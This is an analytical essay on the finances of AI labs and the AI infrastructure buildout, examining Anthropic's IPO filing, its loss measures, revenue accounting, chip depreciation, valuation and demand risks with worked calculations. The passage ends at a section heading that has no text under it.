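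Anthropic's 47% growth in three months would still multiply its revenue by 4.6 if it continued for a year. The previous quarter's 144% growth would have multiplied it by more than 35, a pace no company of this size could keep up for long. A fairer standard is tenfold annual growth, or 78% a quarter. Todd had wondered earlier in the year whether Anthropic could sustain that rate, and it fell well short. Quarterly revenue also rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, noted that this hadn't happened in any earlier quarter in the filing.

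Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic says that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and adding that back would raise growth only to 52%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals', and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

October supports him less than it first seems to. Ehsan calculates that the run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, so it rose by 14% in a month. That is about 48% a quarter, which only matches the third quarter's pace. September must also have been weak, since $71 billion is just 5% above the average rate for July to September. From mid-August to mid-October, growth was slower than in the third quarter, at about 31% a quarter. The fourth-quarter accounts will be a better test than either month. If the October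 run-rate translates directly into recognised revenue, sales have to grow by about 10% a month in November and December for Anthropic to add as many dollars as it did in the third quarter.

### The $80 billion loss

Anthropic's prospectus and the press coverage of it give at least five answers to whether the company made money in the first half of 2026. The two cash figures below come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

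| Measure | First half of 2026 | How it treats the main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion | Counts everything, including changes in the value of debts |
| Operating loss | −$0.69 billion | Counts only the costs of running the business |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.62 billion | Leaves out pay in shares and non-cash donations |
| Cash from operations | +$3.93 billion | Counts cash received and paid |
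| Free cash flow | +$3.45 billion | Also subtracts spending on equipment |

Revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, accounted for $72.4 billion of the net loss. Suppose an investor lends a start-up $100 in return for the right to take ten shares, worth $10 each at the time. A year later the shares are worth $50 each. The start-up now owes the investor something worth $500, so its accounts show a $400 loss, although it hasn't paid any money. The debt disappears when the investor takes the shares.

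The start-up's other owners do bear a cost, because they have given up $500 worth of shares for $100. But a buyer of the stock already accounts for that by dividing the company's value among more shares, so subtracting the loss as well would count it twice. The accounting loss also grows as the company's prospects improve. If investors had lost faith in Anthropic and halved its value, it would have reported a large paper profit under the same rule.

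Amazon's net income for the second quarter included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. The rise in Anthropic's value made Anthropic appear to be losing heavily and Amazon appear more profitable, though neither effect came from additional sales.

The third quarter repeated the pattern, with a net loss of $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion was a change in the value of notes and similar instruments. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the nine-month loss at $104 billion, $94 billion of it an accounting adjustment. Even without the adjustment, the net loss is larger than the operating loss. For the first half, it was about $8.3 billion, compared with an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so financing, taxes and other items must account for the remaining $7.6 billion, roughly.

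The operating figures are more informative about the business. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating expenses rose by about 65% while its revenue rose by 47%, and a profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blames $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. It says short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

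The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the same compute had cost 12% less under a longer contract, Anthropic would have broken even. But a company rents at short notice when it hasn't reserved enough compute, and Anthropic could easily do that again if demand keeps exceeding its plans. Reserving more is also risky, because Anthropic would have to pay for most of that capacity even if demand fell short.

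### Costs that adjusted profit leaves out

Each company defines adjusted operating income for itself. Anthropic's version excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges. In the third quarter, the adjustment turned a $567 million loss into a $2.46 billion profit, a difference of about $3.0 billion. The donation programme accounted for $2.0 billion of that, so share-based pay must have accounted for most of the remaining $1.0 billion. That remainder equals about $190,000 for the quarter for each of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September.

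Paying employees in shares uses no cash, so it can't cause the company to run out of money. A lender may therefore have reason to leave share pay out of the company's costs. An investor who asks whether the business earns more than it costs should include it, because the shares reduce the other owners' stakes, and employees would presumably want cash if they didn't get shares. The company can't easily avoid this expense when its researchers can move to a rival lab.

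Excluding the donations is easier to justify than excluding the share pay, at least if Anthropic doesn't match donations on this scale every quarter. Counting the share pay as a cost but not the donations gives a third-quarter profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That is probably the fairest single figure for the underlying business in that quarter, though it would be reasonable to wait for a few more quarters before treating a $2 billion charge as unusual.

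Cash from operations looks better than any measure of profit. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, and any business's cash flow can exceed its profit when customers pay early or it pays suppliers later. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, which implies that it has used only about $10 billion since its founding in 2021. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, which would mean it has used about $19 billion. Both amounts are far smaller than the reported loss of $104 billion in nine months.

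But the cash figures depend heavily on how Anthropic gets its computers. It spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half because it rents most of them. Tully describes a new plan for Anthropic to buy some of the chips itself. It would pay for those chips immediately but deduct their cost from profit gradually, over the years they are in use. Anthropic could therefore keep reporting an operating profit while its free cash flow turned sharply negative. People who cite the $3.9 billion today should also cite the cash figure if that happens.

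Leaving out the cost of training new models would change the verdict even more. Tully puts Anthropic's compute costs in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, and the effect depends on how much of that went on training. With three assumed shares, the second-quarter result would look like this:

| Assumed share of compute used for training | Operating profit without training costs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
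| 25% | $2.4 billion | 21% |
| 50% | $3.8 billion | 33% |
| 75% | $5.2 billion | 45% |

The reported margin was 8%. Quoting a lab's profit "excluding training" without giving the cost of training therefore omits the most important number.

There is a serious argument for separating a lab's annual profit or loss from the return on each model. Suppose a hypothetical lab spends $1 billion on training its first model. In the second year, that model earns $3 billion after running costs, and the lab spends $6 billion on training a second. In the third year, the second model earns $18 billion after running costs, and the lab spends $36 billion on training a third. The lab's accounts show growing losses of $1 billion, $3 billion and $18 billion, even though the first two models each earned three times what they cost to train. If the lab had not trained the third model, it would have made a profit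 of $18 billion that year.

A lab may not be able to skip training the next model. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, Anthropic's growth suffered within months of its models comparing badly with other companies', so a lab that stopped training could expect to lose customers quickly. In that case, training is closer to a shop's spending on new stock than to the cost of building the shop. Each new model also puts more money at risk. By the third year, the imaginary lab has spent $36 billion on a model that hasn't earned anything yet. The first two models earned $21 billion together, which won't cover that spending if the third disappoints.

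### Sales through other companies' clouds

Many customers buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell it on their cloud platforms and keep part of the price. If a customer pays Amazon $100 and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 cost under gross reporting, whereas it would record $84 of revenue under net reporting. The profit is the same either way, but revenue is 19% higher under gross reporting.

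Anthropic reports gross. It argues that it is the "principal" in these sales, since it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service, and accounting rules tell a principal to count the whole sale. OpenAI reports net, counting only its share of what Microsoft and other partners sell. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thinks either method is acceptable in principle if the company sticks to it. (He has less patience with run-rates, and compares the fixation on them to studying a kindergarten child's report card.)

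OpenAI has told its investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. A leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough estimate of the effect in 2025. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article that relays Reuters' account of the draft, reports that $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales that year, 47% of the total, went through Amazon and Google. Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about $351 million of this, or 16%. Reporting revenue net of that share would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 figure by less than 8%.

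At this year's sales volumes, the same percentages come to billions of dollars. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that more than 40% of revenue still comes through the three cloud marketplaces, and criticize Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays each partner. If the partners still keep 16%, net reporting would reduce the $81 billion run-rate by $5 billion to $6 billion. That would leave about $75 billion, still about 1.5 times OpenAI's $50 billion.

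That comparison is rough, because the two dates are more than three weeks apart and the fees may have changed. Converting OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's method is harder. If Microsoft sells $100 of service based on OpenAI's models and passes on $20, net reporting counts only the $20, and an outsider can't work out the original $100 without knowing the revenue-sharing terms. Investors who tried to put the companies on the same basis concluded that they didn't have enough information. A headline that ranks the two by run-rate alone compares figures calculated in different ways, even if the order is correct.

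### The comparison with Uber and Amazon

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 lost per dollar of sales. Bernstein and Cummings used this figure, along with Anthropic's $1.76, to compare the two companies with Uber and Amazon. They used operating losses, so the revalued notes don't distort their ratios.

For Anthropic, though, the comparison is out of date. Over the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. That is far lower than Uber's 2016 loss, which Bernstein and Cummings put below 80 cents per dollar. It is also lower than Amazon's, which may have been as high as 30 cents, depending on what they mean by "more than five times." They published three weeks before Anthropic's public filing, so anyone who now repeats the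 $1.76 figure as a description of the company is more at fault than they are.

Dividing a year's costs by the same year's sales makes a fast-growing lab look worse than a slower-growing one with equally good prospects. Much of what Anthropic spent in 2025 went towards models and staff that brought in revenue in 2026, when sales were many times higher. If Anthropic's revenue had stayed flat, the ratio would have been a fair warning, and nobody could have been certain in 2025 that revenue would grow.

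The three kinds of company also record revenue differently. Amazon in 1999 mostly sold goods itself and recorded the full price. Uber mostly recorded only its own share of each fare, so its loss would have been much smaller as a portion of what passengers paid. Anthropic records the full price of sales through its cloud partners. If it had recorded only its own share, its 2025 loss would have been about $1.90 per dollar of revenue. These differences are a reason not to put much weight on the exact multiples, though they don't make Anthropic's 2025 loss small.

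Bernstein and Cummings's point about the size of the losses has held up better. They calculate that OpenAI lost roughly 75% as much in one year as Uber lost in eight. A ratio can improve while the loss in dollars grows, and investors have to cover that loss. They are also right to be suspicious of the precedent, because optimists seldom mention the companies that lost money for years and then closed.

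It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's ratio of operating loss to revenue will improve this year. If it takes in the $35 billion it expects, an operating loss of $56 billion would leave the ratio unchanged, and it would have to lose less than about $28 billion to do as well as Uber did in 2016. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale and expects to list in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, so outsiders may not see the figures until then unless there is another leak.

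## How much revenue the investment requires

The labs' accounts show only part of the spending on AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computers from companies that spend far more than they do. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, adds up the capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets) of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The total was about $97 billion in 2020. By 2025 it had passed $400 billion, and this year it should exceed $800 billion. For the first time, that is more than the cash the five companies' businesses generate. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment in American data centres to total about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways or electrification took.

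These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out rent. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) cites a Moody's estimate that the biggest technology companies have over half a trillion dollars of data-centre leases that don't appear on their balance sheets. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, warns in Pringle's *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (2026) that revenues can't keep paying for both the construction and shareholders' returns.

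### From an outlay to a yearly revenue

To work out what revenue would be enough, suppose a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years. Its investors require a yearly return of r. Out of each dollar of revenue, a share m is left after running costs such as electricity, repairs and staff, and the tax rate is t. If revenue R is the same every year, the company's yearly cash after tax is

(1 − t) × m × R + t × K / n

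The last term is the tax the company saves by deducting the cost of the equipment in equal parts. The investment earns the required return if the present value of this cash equals K, which gives

R = (K / A − t × K / n) / ((1 − t) × m), where A = (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / r

A is today's value of receiving $1 a year for n years. Take an outlay of $1 trillion, a life of six years, a required return of 10%, a cash margin of 50% and a tax rate of 20%:

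1. A is about 4.36, so investors need $1 trillion ÷ 4.36, or $230 billion of cash a year.
2. The tax deduction supplies $33 billion of that, which leaves $196 billion.
3. Each dollar of revenue leaves 50 cents after running costs and 40 cents after tax, so the company needs $491 billion of revenue a year.

Over six years, that comes to $2.94 for every dollar invested. The table shows the effect of making one input at a time twice as unfavourable while keeping the others the same.

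| Change | Revenue needed per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $491 billion | – |
| Outlay of $2 trillion | $981 billion | 100% |
| Cash margin of 25% | $981 billion | 100% |
| Life of three years | $839 billion | 71% |
| Required return of 20% | $668 billion | 36% |
| Tax rate of 40% | $543 billion | 11% |

Raising the required return from 8% to 12% increases the required revenue only from about $457 billion to $525 billion. The margin matters far more, and nobody knows what it will be once competition settles down. Gary Marcus thinks hyperscalers could end up like airlines, with high expenses, intense competition and thin margins (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). The outlay is also uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at $41 billion, about half of what Zitron assumed.

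Delay would also raise the annual revenue required. If the equipment earned nothing for its first two years, the company would need about $816 billion in each of the remaining four, assuming it had other profits to set the tax deductions against. About a third of a campus's cost is buildings and power supply, which last longer than the computing equipment. If they lasted 20 years, the annual requirement would fall from $491 billion to about $417 billion for as long as the first set of chips was running.

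### From $200 billion to $18 trillion

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made this kind of calculation famous in 2023 with a cruder method. He doubled Nvidia's yearly chip sales to cover the other costs of data centres, then doubled the result to give AI sellers a 50% margin. That produced a "$200 billion question" in 2023 and a $600 billion one in 2024. The newsletter writer nothinglinear, in *The AI Bubble?*, puts the current figure at about $3 trillion, twice an estimated $1.5 trillion of industry-wide spending on AI infrastructure this year. Cahn's method can't show how quickly the revenue has to arrive, because it doesn't include an asset life or a rate of return.

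Others have since tried to estimate the required revenue more exactly. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper, quotes an estimate from the bank JPMorgan. The Australian share-trading service nabtrade (2026) published an estimate with all its assumptions. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, by the Fortune journalist Joshua Hong (2026), reports figures from the research firm Gartner, and Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026) gives figures from the consultancy Bain. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, by Bernstein and Cummings (2026), gives the largest total.

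| Estimate | Investment | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $5 trillion over five years | $650 billion a year |
| nabtrade | $5.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion a year |
| Gartner | Data centres up to 2030 | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $5.7 trillion, 2026 to 2030 | $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years |
| Bain | Computing investment projected to 2031 | $6 trillion a year by 2031 |

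The nabtrade figure assumes an eight-year life, a 12% return and a 40% cash margin. With those inputs and a tax rate of zero, the formula above gives $2.67 trillion. A 20% tax rate would raise that to about $2.9 trillion.

JPMorgan's estimate seems inconsistent with the others. Revenue of $650 billion a year for six years totals $3.9 trillion, which is less than the $5 trillion investment even before paying for electricity and staff. The estimate can only work if the revenue continues for much longer than a chip lasts, which would add the cost of replacement chips.

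Bernstein and Cummings's total sounds outlandish but follows from fairly ordinary assumptions. At $2.94 of revenue per dollar invested, as in the worked case, $5.7 trillion requires $16.8 trillion, comfortably inside their range. Their range depends on how much the investors want. For the $1.2 trillion that six companies had already spent since 2024, they calculate that revenue over the next six years must reach $2.4 trillion to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match what the companies earn on their existing businesses. So far these investments have brought in $277 billion. (The six are the five in Van Nieuwerburgh's total plus SpaceX.)

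Bain estimates that it would take $6 trillion in yearly revenue to fund the computing investment now projected, which is separate from repaying what has already been spent. McGeever (2026), in *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*, reports that currently identifiable uses account for only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that. The rest would have to come from sources such as robotics and products that don't exist yet. Bain doesn't predict that the industry will earn the full amount. If revenue falls short, companies can build less, which would reduce the revenue they need.

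Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of its $8.5 trillion to arrive by 2030. A shortfall in 2030 is less serious than it sounds, because a data centre that opens in 2029 will have most of its earning life ahead of it. SiliconANGLE (2025) forecast a similar gap, with nearly $4 trillion spent and just under $2 trillion earned by 2030, but expected yearly revenue to catch up in 2032 and large gains by the mid-2030s. Investors who believe that forecast must be willing to wait for those gains, and lenders who want their money back in 2030 may not be.

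### What 53% a year would mean

Callum Williams of *The Economist* put several such estimates side by side. Bernstein and Cummings, whose own estimate is among them, take from the comparison that companies need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of added yearly AI revenue by 2030. That is five to six times what they now earn. To grow 5.5-fold in four years, revenue has to rise each year by a factor of

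5.5^(1/4) = 1.53

or 53%. Recent growth has been much faster than that, since the leading AI developers more than quadrupled their revenue in 2025 on Todd's figures, and Anthropic grew by 47% in a single disappointing quarter. The trouble is that the later years are so large. In the last of the four, buyers would have to add nearly $1 trillion to their yearly spending on AI.

The starting point is also doubtful. If $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion is five to six times the present level, the present level is about $500 billion. But in September Bernstein and Cummings wrote that six hyperscalers needed $520 billion to $850 billion next year, three to four and a half times what they made this year. That puts this year's figure at $175 billion to $190 billion. Starting from $180 billion, reaching the same target would take roughly 15-fold growth, or 98% a year, rather than five- to six-fold growth.

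The larger figure presumably covers more companies, and it may count some money twice. If a law firm pays a lab $100 and the lab pays a hyperscaler $60 for compute, adding the lab's and the hyperscaler's sales gives $160 of AI revenue, though the law firm paid only $100. Such a total is fine for tracking growth, but it makes the gap look too small if the target counts only what customers pay.

Figures for the hyperscalers' AI revenue can also be too low. When AI helps Meta choose which advertisement to show, the extra income is counted as advertising sales, and outsiders can't tell how much of it to credit to the data centres. Some of the AI revenue that is counted comes from labs in which the hyperscalers own shares, and Bernstein and Cummings note that excluding it would raise the revenue still needed.

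None of this makes the comparison useless, but "five to six times" is only as good as the $500 billion underneath it.

### How long a chip lasts

In the formula, a chip's life determines how long investors have to get their money back. It also determines the yearly cost in company accounts, because accountants spread the price of equipment over the years they expect it to be useful, a practice called depreciation. A company that buys $100 billion of chips records a cost of $16.7 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, and $33.3 billion a year if it expects them to last three.

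Suppose the company's $100 billion of chips bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. If it depreciates them over six years, it reports an annual profit of $13.3 billion. If it depreciates them over three, it reports an annual loss of $3.3 billion, though it receives the same cash either way. If it chooses six years and the chips turn out to be worthless after three, it must write off the remaining $50 billion at once. By then it will have collected $90 billion, which is $10 billion less than the chips cost.

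In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of depreciating their Nvidia hardware over too many years. According to Advisor Perspectives' *AI Bear Case*, the companies use five or six years, while Burry thinks two or three is realistic. If he is right, they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028, which by 2028 would inflate Oracle's profit by nearly 27% and Meta's by nearly 21%.

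If Burry is right about the chips, his $176 billion estimate is probably too low by now, because the companies have raised their spending a lot since he made it. Equipment accounts for two thirds of the $800 billion for 2026, or about $530 billion. Depreciating it over three years instead of six would add about $89 billion of cost in each of the first three years. That figure is somewhat too high, because not all of the $800 billion goes on AI campuses.

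Defenders correctly reply that depreciation doesn't use any cash, and that Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion in cash in 2025 regardless of how it depreciates its servers. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the whole business is fake. But cash from operations leaves out chip purchases, so it doesn't help much in judging whether the investment will be repaid. The same article cites a projection that Alphabet's cash flow after those purchases will drop from $73 billion to about $8 billion this year.

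The companies disagree about how long chips last. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, says it is "incredibly comfortable" with six years, because it has found new customers for chips when their first contracts ended, on average after four years. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that CoreWeave's rivals Nebius and Scaleway think four and three years, respectively, are more realistic. Friedman's *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset* reports that Amazon cut its figure from six years to five in February 2025. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for one to three years, because chips wear out and better ones appear quickly, though it invites corrections.

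Old chips can keep running for years. Microsoft didn't retire its cloud machines based on Nvidia's V100 until September 2025, more than seven years after it introduced them. But resale prices fall much faster than they would on a six-year schedule. Friedman gives $25,000 to $40,000 for a new H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, and $7,000 to $12,000 for one that is over two years old. At the midpoints of those ranges, the older chip has kept about 30% of its value. A six-year schedule would leave 67% after two years, and a three-year schedule would leave 33%. Friedman warns that these prices vary wildly, so the match with Burry's three-year schedule may be partly luck.

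Both sides can be right about the facts, because an owner will keep a chip running for as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Suppose $100 billion of chips last six years, but the cash they bring in falls by 30% each year as newer chips push down rental prices. To earn a 10% return, they must bring in about $43 billion in the first year. Chips with steady earnings that lasted only three years would need to bring in $40 billion a year. The continued use of old chips is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that the investment will earn a good return, and rental prices would be more informative.

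Friedman describes cloud rents for H100s falling by 44%, which supports Burry's view. The 2026 shortage is evidence against it, since Anthropic paid well above its usual contract prices for $5 billion of short-notice compute in a single quarter. In a shortage that severe, even a four-year-old chip is worth having. We don't yet know whether that will still be true in 2029, after several more years of construction.

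### What Anthropic's share price assumes

Anthropic's share price has reflected investors' estimates of its future profits since trading began on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reports that they were down to $82.78 five days after the debut. The company was then worth about $1.5 trillion, some 40 times its sales over the past year. On 4 December the shares closed at $91.88, up 11% in a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

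Press reports can give two values for a company at the same share price. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), a Reuters story, valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion based on existing shares and $1.7 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts the shares that employees and others have a right to receive. The second figure is better for this purpose because those people will share in the profits too. At the 4 December price, the fully diluted value was about $1.65 trillion.

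Suppose buyers want 10% a year, receive no dividends for five years, and expect Anthropic to trade at 25 times its yearly profit by then. The profit they are counting on is

value today × (1 + return)^years / multiple = $1.65 trillion × 1.1^5 / 25 = $106 billion

For comparison, nothinglinear estimates Nvidia's latest yearly profit at roughly $120 billion. With an after-tax profit margin of 25%, Anthropic would need about $425 billion of sales, 5.2 times its October run-rate of $81 billion. That requires growth of 39% a year, which does not seem extreme for a company that has been growing several times faster.

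The margin is the more demanding assumption. At the roughly 8% that Anthropic earned in the third quarter, excluding its charitable donations, $106 billion of profit would require more than $1.3 trillion of sales even before tax. The profit needed also depends on the multiple. Investors who expect little further growth might pay only 15 times profit, which would raise the required profit to $177 billion. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook told Reuters that "the growth plan is largely priced in". Three brokers were more hopeful and set price targets of up to $150, which would value Anthropic at about $2.7 trillion.

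An AI company's share price reflects what some buyers believe about its future profits, and it deserves some weight because they have money at stake. But when an early shareholder sells at a gain, the money comes from another investor who hopes for profits later, so the gain isn't a return for investors as a whole. That return has to come from what customers pay, after costs.

The share price is only a rough measure of what investors believe. The shares fell by a quarter between the opening trade and 24 November, although Anthropic's latest accounts had been public since 2 November. The offering covered only about 5% of the fully diluted shares, so a small group of buyers and sellers set the value of all the rest. Some of those buyers were index funds, which buy shares automatically rather than because of a view about the company. Dina cites an estimate that these funds could buy up to 30%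 of the shares on offer.

On 4 December, investors in the same company were up 11% if they had bought at the offer price and down 18% if they had bought at the opening trade. The price a buyer pays matters over longer periods too. Advisor Perspectives points out that Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried the early internet, had real revenue in 2000. Its shares still fell by 80% and took most of two decades to recover, longer than Amazon's.

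## Whether demand would last without cheap prices and supplier finance

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. Sceptics doubt this demand will last. They argue that suppliers have paid for part of it, prices are falling too fast for revenue to keep up, and customers have begun to limit their spending.

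### Following one dollar

In circular finance, a chip or cloud company invests in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on the investor's products. Suppose it costs a cloud company 60 cents to supply a dollar's worth of compute:

1. The cloud company pays a lab $1 and receives shares.
2. The lab pays the $1 back for compute, and the cloud company records $1 of sales and 40 cents of profit.
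3. The cloud company has now spent 60 cents on supplying the compute, and it owns shares that cost it $1.

If the lab then uses the compute to serve customers who pay it $1.50, the demand was real, and the cloud company only helped the lab buy sooner, much as a seed merchant helps a farmer by letting him pay after the harvest. If nobody wants what the lab makes, the shares become worthless and the cloud company writes off $1. That leaves it 60 cents worse off after the earlier profit, and its sales figures overstated demand.

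Ordinary supplier credit has a due date, so a missed payment usually reveals a bad loan. When a cloud company instead finances a lab by buying its shares, no payment comes due. As long as new investors pay more for those shares, the cloud company can report a gain, and weak demand can stay hidden for years.

A useful check is whether the lab could have paid for its compute out of its own sales. Anthropic couldn't in 2025. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relays a Reuters report that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure that year. Its revenue was about $4.6 billion, so investors must have covered at least $2.7 billion. It could in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion, its compute bill was at most $12 billion, and the business took in more cash than it spent. Zitron (2026), in *The AI Demand Bubble*, points out that Google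 invested $10 billion in Anthropic this year and Amazon invested $5 billion. But by then Anthropic didn't need their money to pay its cloud bills.

The circularity argument applies more strongly to OpenAI, whose revenue covered only about 38% of its operating costs in 2025. Investors paid the rest. Zitron counts $50 billion of investment from Amazon, which also sells OpenAI compute. Unless OpenAI's finances have improved a lot this year, it is still paying its cloud suppliers partly with investors' money. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

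Suppliers can also support demand without handing over any money. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a guarantee of up to $105 billion that Nvidia signed in August for a data-centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI is to pay rent. Nvidia has to pay only if a tenant named in the agreement goes bankrupt or defaults. Lenders will presumably finance the campus more readily because of the guarantee, so Nvidia may sell more chips.

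### Does Anthropic sell below cost?

Zitron writes that OpenAI and Anthropic "cannot exist without being funneled tens of billions of dollars each year". If investors are subsidising low prices on that scale, demand might disappear once customers have to pay the full cost.

This was a fair description of Anthropic in early 2025. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it then spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the third quarter at 58 cents. These figures include compute for research and training. Kahn gives only $2.4 billion as the cost of serving customers in the first half, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. (He lists another $9.7 billion for research compute. Adding the two would make the first quarter's compute bill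 larger than all of Anthropic's operating costs in that quarter, so the $9.7 billion is probably the whole bill.)

Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was 3.3% of its revenue. If it had charged 3.4% more and kept all its customers, it would have broken even. A subsidy that small can't explain the demand. The company did receive $110.8 billion from investors in the first half alone, by Parekh's count, but it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so most of that money was still there.

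Some of Anthropic's products could carry a larger subsidy. Heavy users of a flat monthly subscription may cost more than they pay, even if the average customer doesn't. Axios reports that when GitHub moved its coding assistant Copilot to usage-based billing, the cost of heavy use shocked some customers. The cloud companies might also be undercharging Anthropic. But Anthropic's third-quarter prices would fall short of the true cost of compute only if the cloud companies were charging it less than 58% of that cost. That is unlikely, because about half of the bill was for compute that Anthropic rented at short notice for more than its usual price.

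Zitron's claim is therefore out of date for Anthropic. It may still hold for OpenAI, which hasn't published accounts for this year.

### When prices fall 13-fold

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a lab kept selling the same capability and the price fell that fast, the lab would have to sell about 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue level.

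Labs don't sell the same capability for long, though. Suppose customers who account for a share u of a lab's sales move up to a new model at the old price, and the rest keep the old capability at a thirteenth of the price. For revenue to stay level, usage has to grow by a factor of

1 / (u + (1 − u) / 13)

| Share of sales that moves up | Growth in usage needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 times |
| 25% | 3.3 times |
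| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 75% | 1.3 times |
| 100% | none |

Even if only half of the business moves up, most of the problem goes away. But it comes back every year, so the lab has to keep making models that are worth the old price.

So far, enough customers seem to have moved up. Anthropic lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter, only 3.5% of its revenue. Its revenue per dollar of compute also rose about fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which would have been very unlikely if competition had pushed its prices down as fast as its costs. The ratio fell in the third quarter, when compute spending grew by 77% and revenue by 47%, although the expensive compute bought at short notice must explain part of the decline.

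### Cheaper open-weight models

A lab can charge a premium for a capability only until a cheaper model matches it. The blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a sceptic's list of signs that the AI bubble is about to deflate, compares prices for a million tokens of input plus a million of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $5.22, compared with $30 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $35 for GPT-5.5. The American models still performed better in most direct comparisons, though sometimes only slightly, and their makers have since replaced them.

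Whether the saving is worth it depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a job uses a million input tokens and a million output tokens, and Claude fails on 10% of such jobs and DeepSeek on 15% (both rates are invented). The cheaper model saves about $25 a job but causes one extra failure in every 20 jobs, so it is the better buy unless a failure costs more than about $500 to fix. A firm summarising old documents would probably choose DeepSeek, and a bank changing its payment software probably wouldn't.

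*Portents Of Doom* also cites figures from the economist Torsten Slok on token use among the 20 most popular models. Customers used 80% as many tokens on Chinese models as on American ones in May, and 185% as many in June. At a sixth of the price, 185% of the tokens brings in only about 31% of the revenue, so the figures don't show the disaster for the American labs that the post describes. The ratio also more than doubled in a month, which makes it an unreliable guide to the trend. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter, so cheap models appear to have taken a large share of token use but a much smaller share of revenue.

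The open-weight models can still reduce American labs' returns without winning the most valuable work. If they match each new American model within six months, a lab has about six months to earn back what it spent on training that model.

### Customers who set limits

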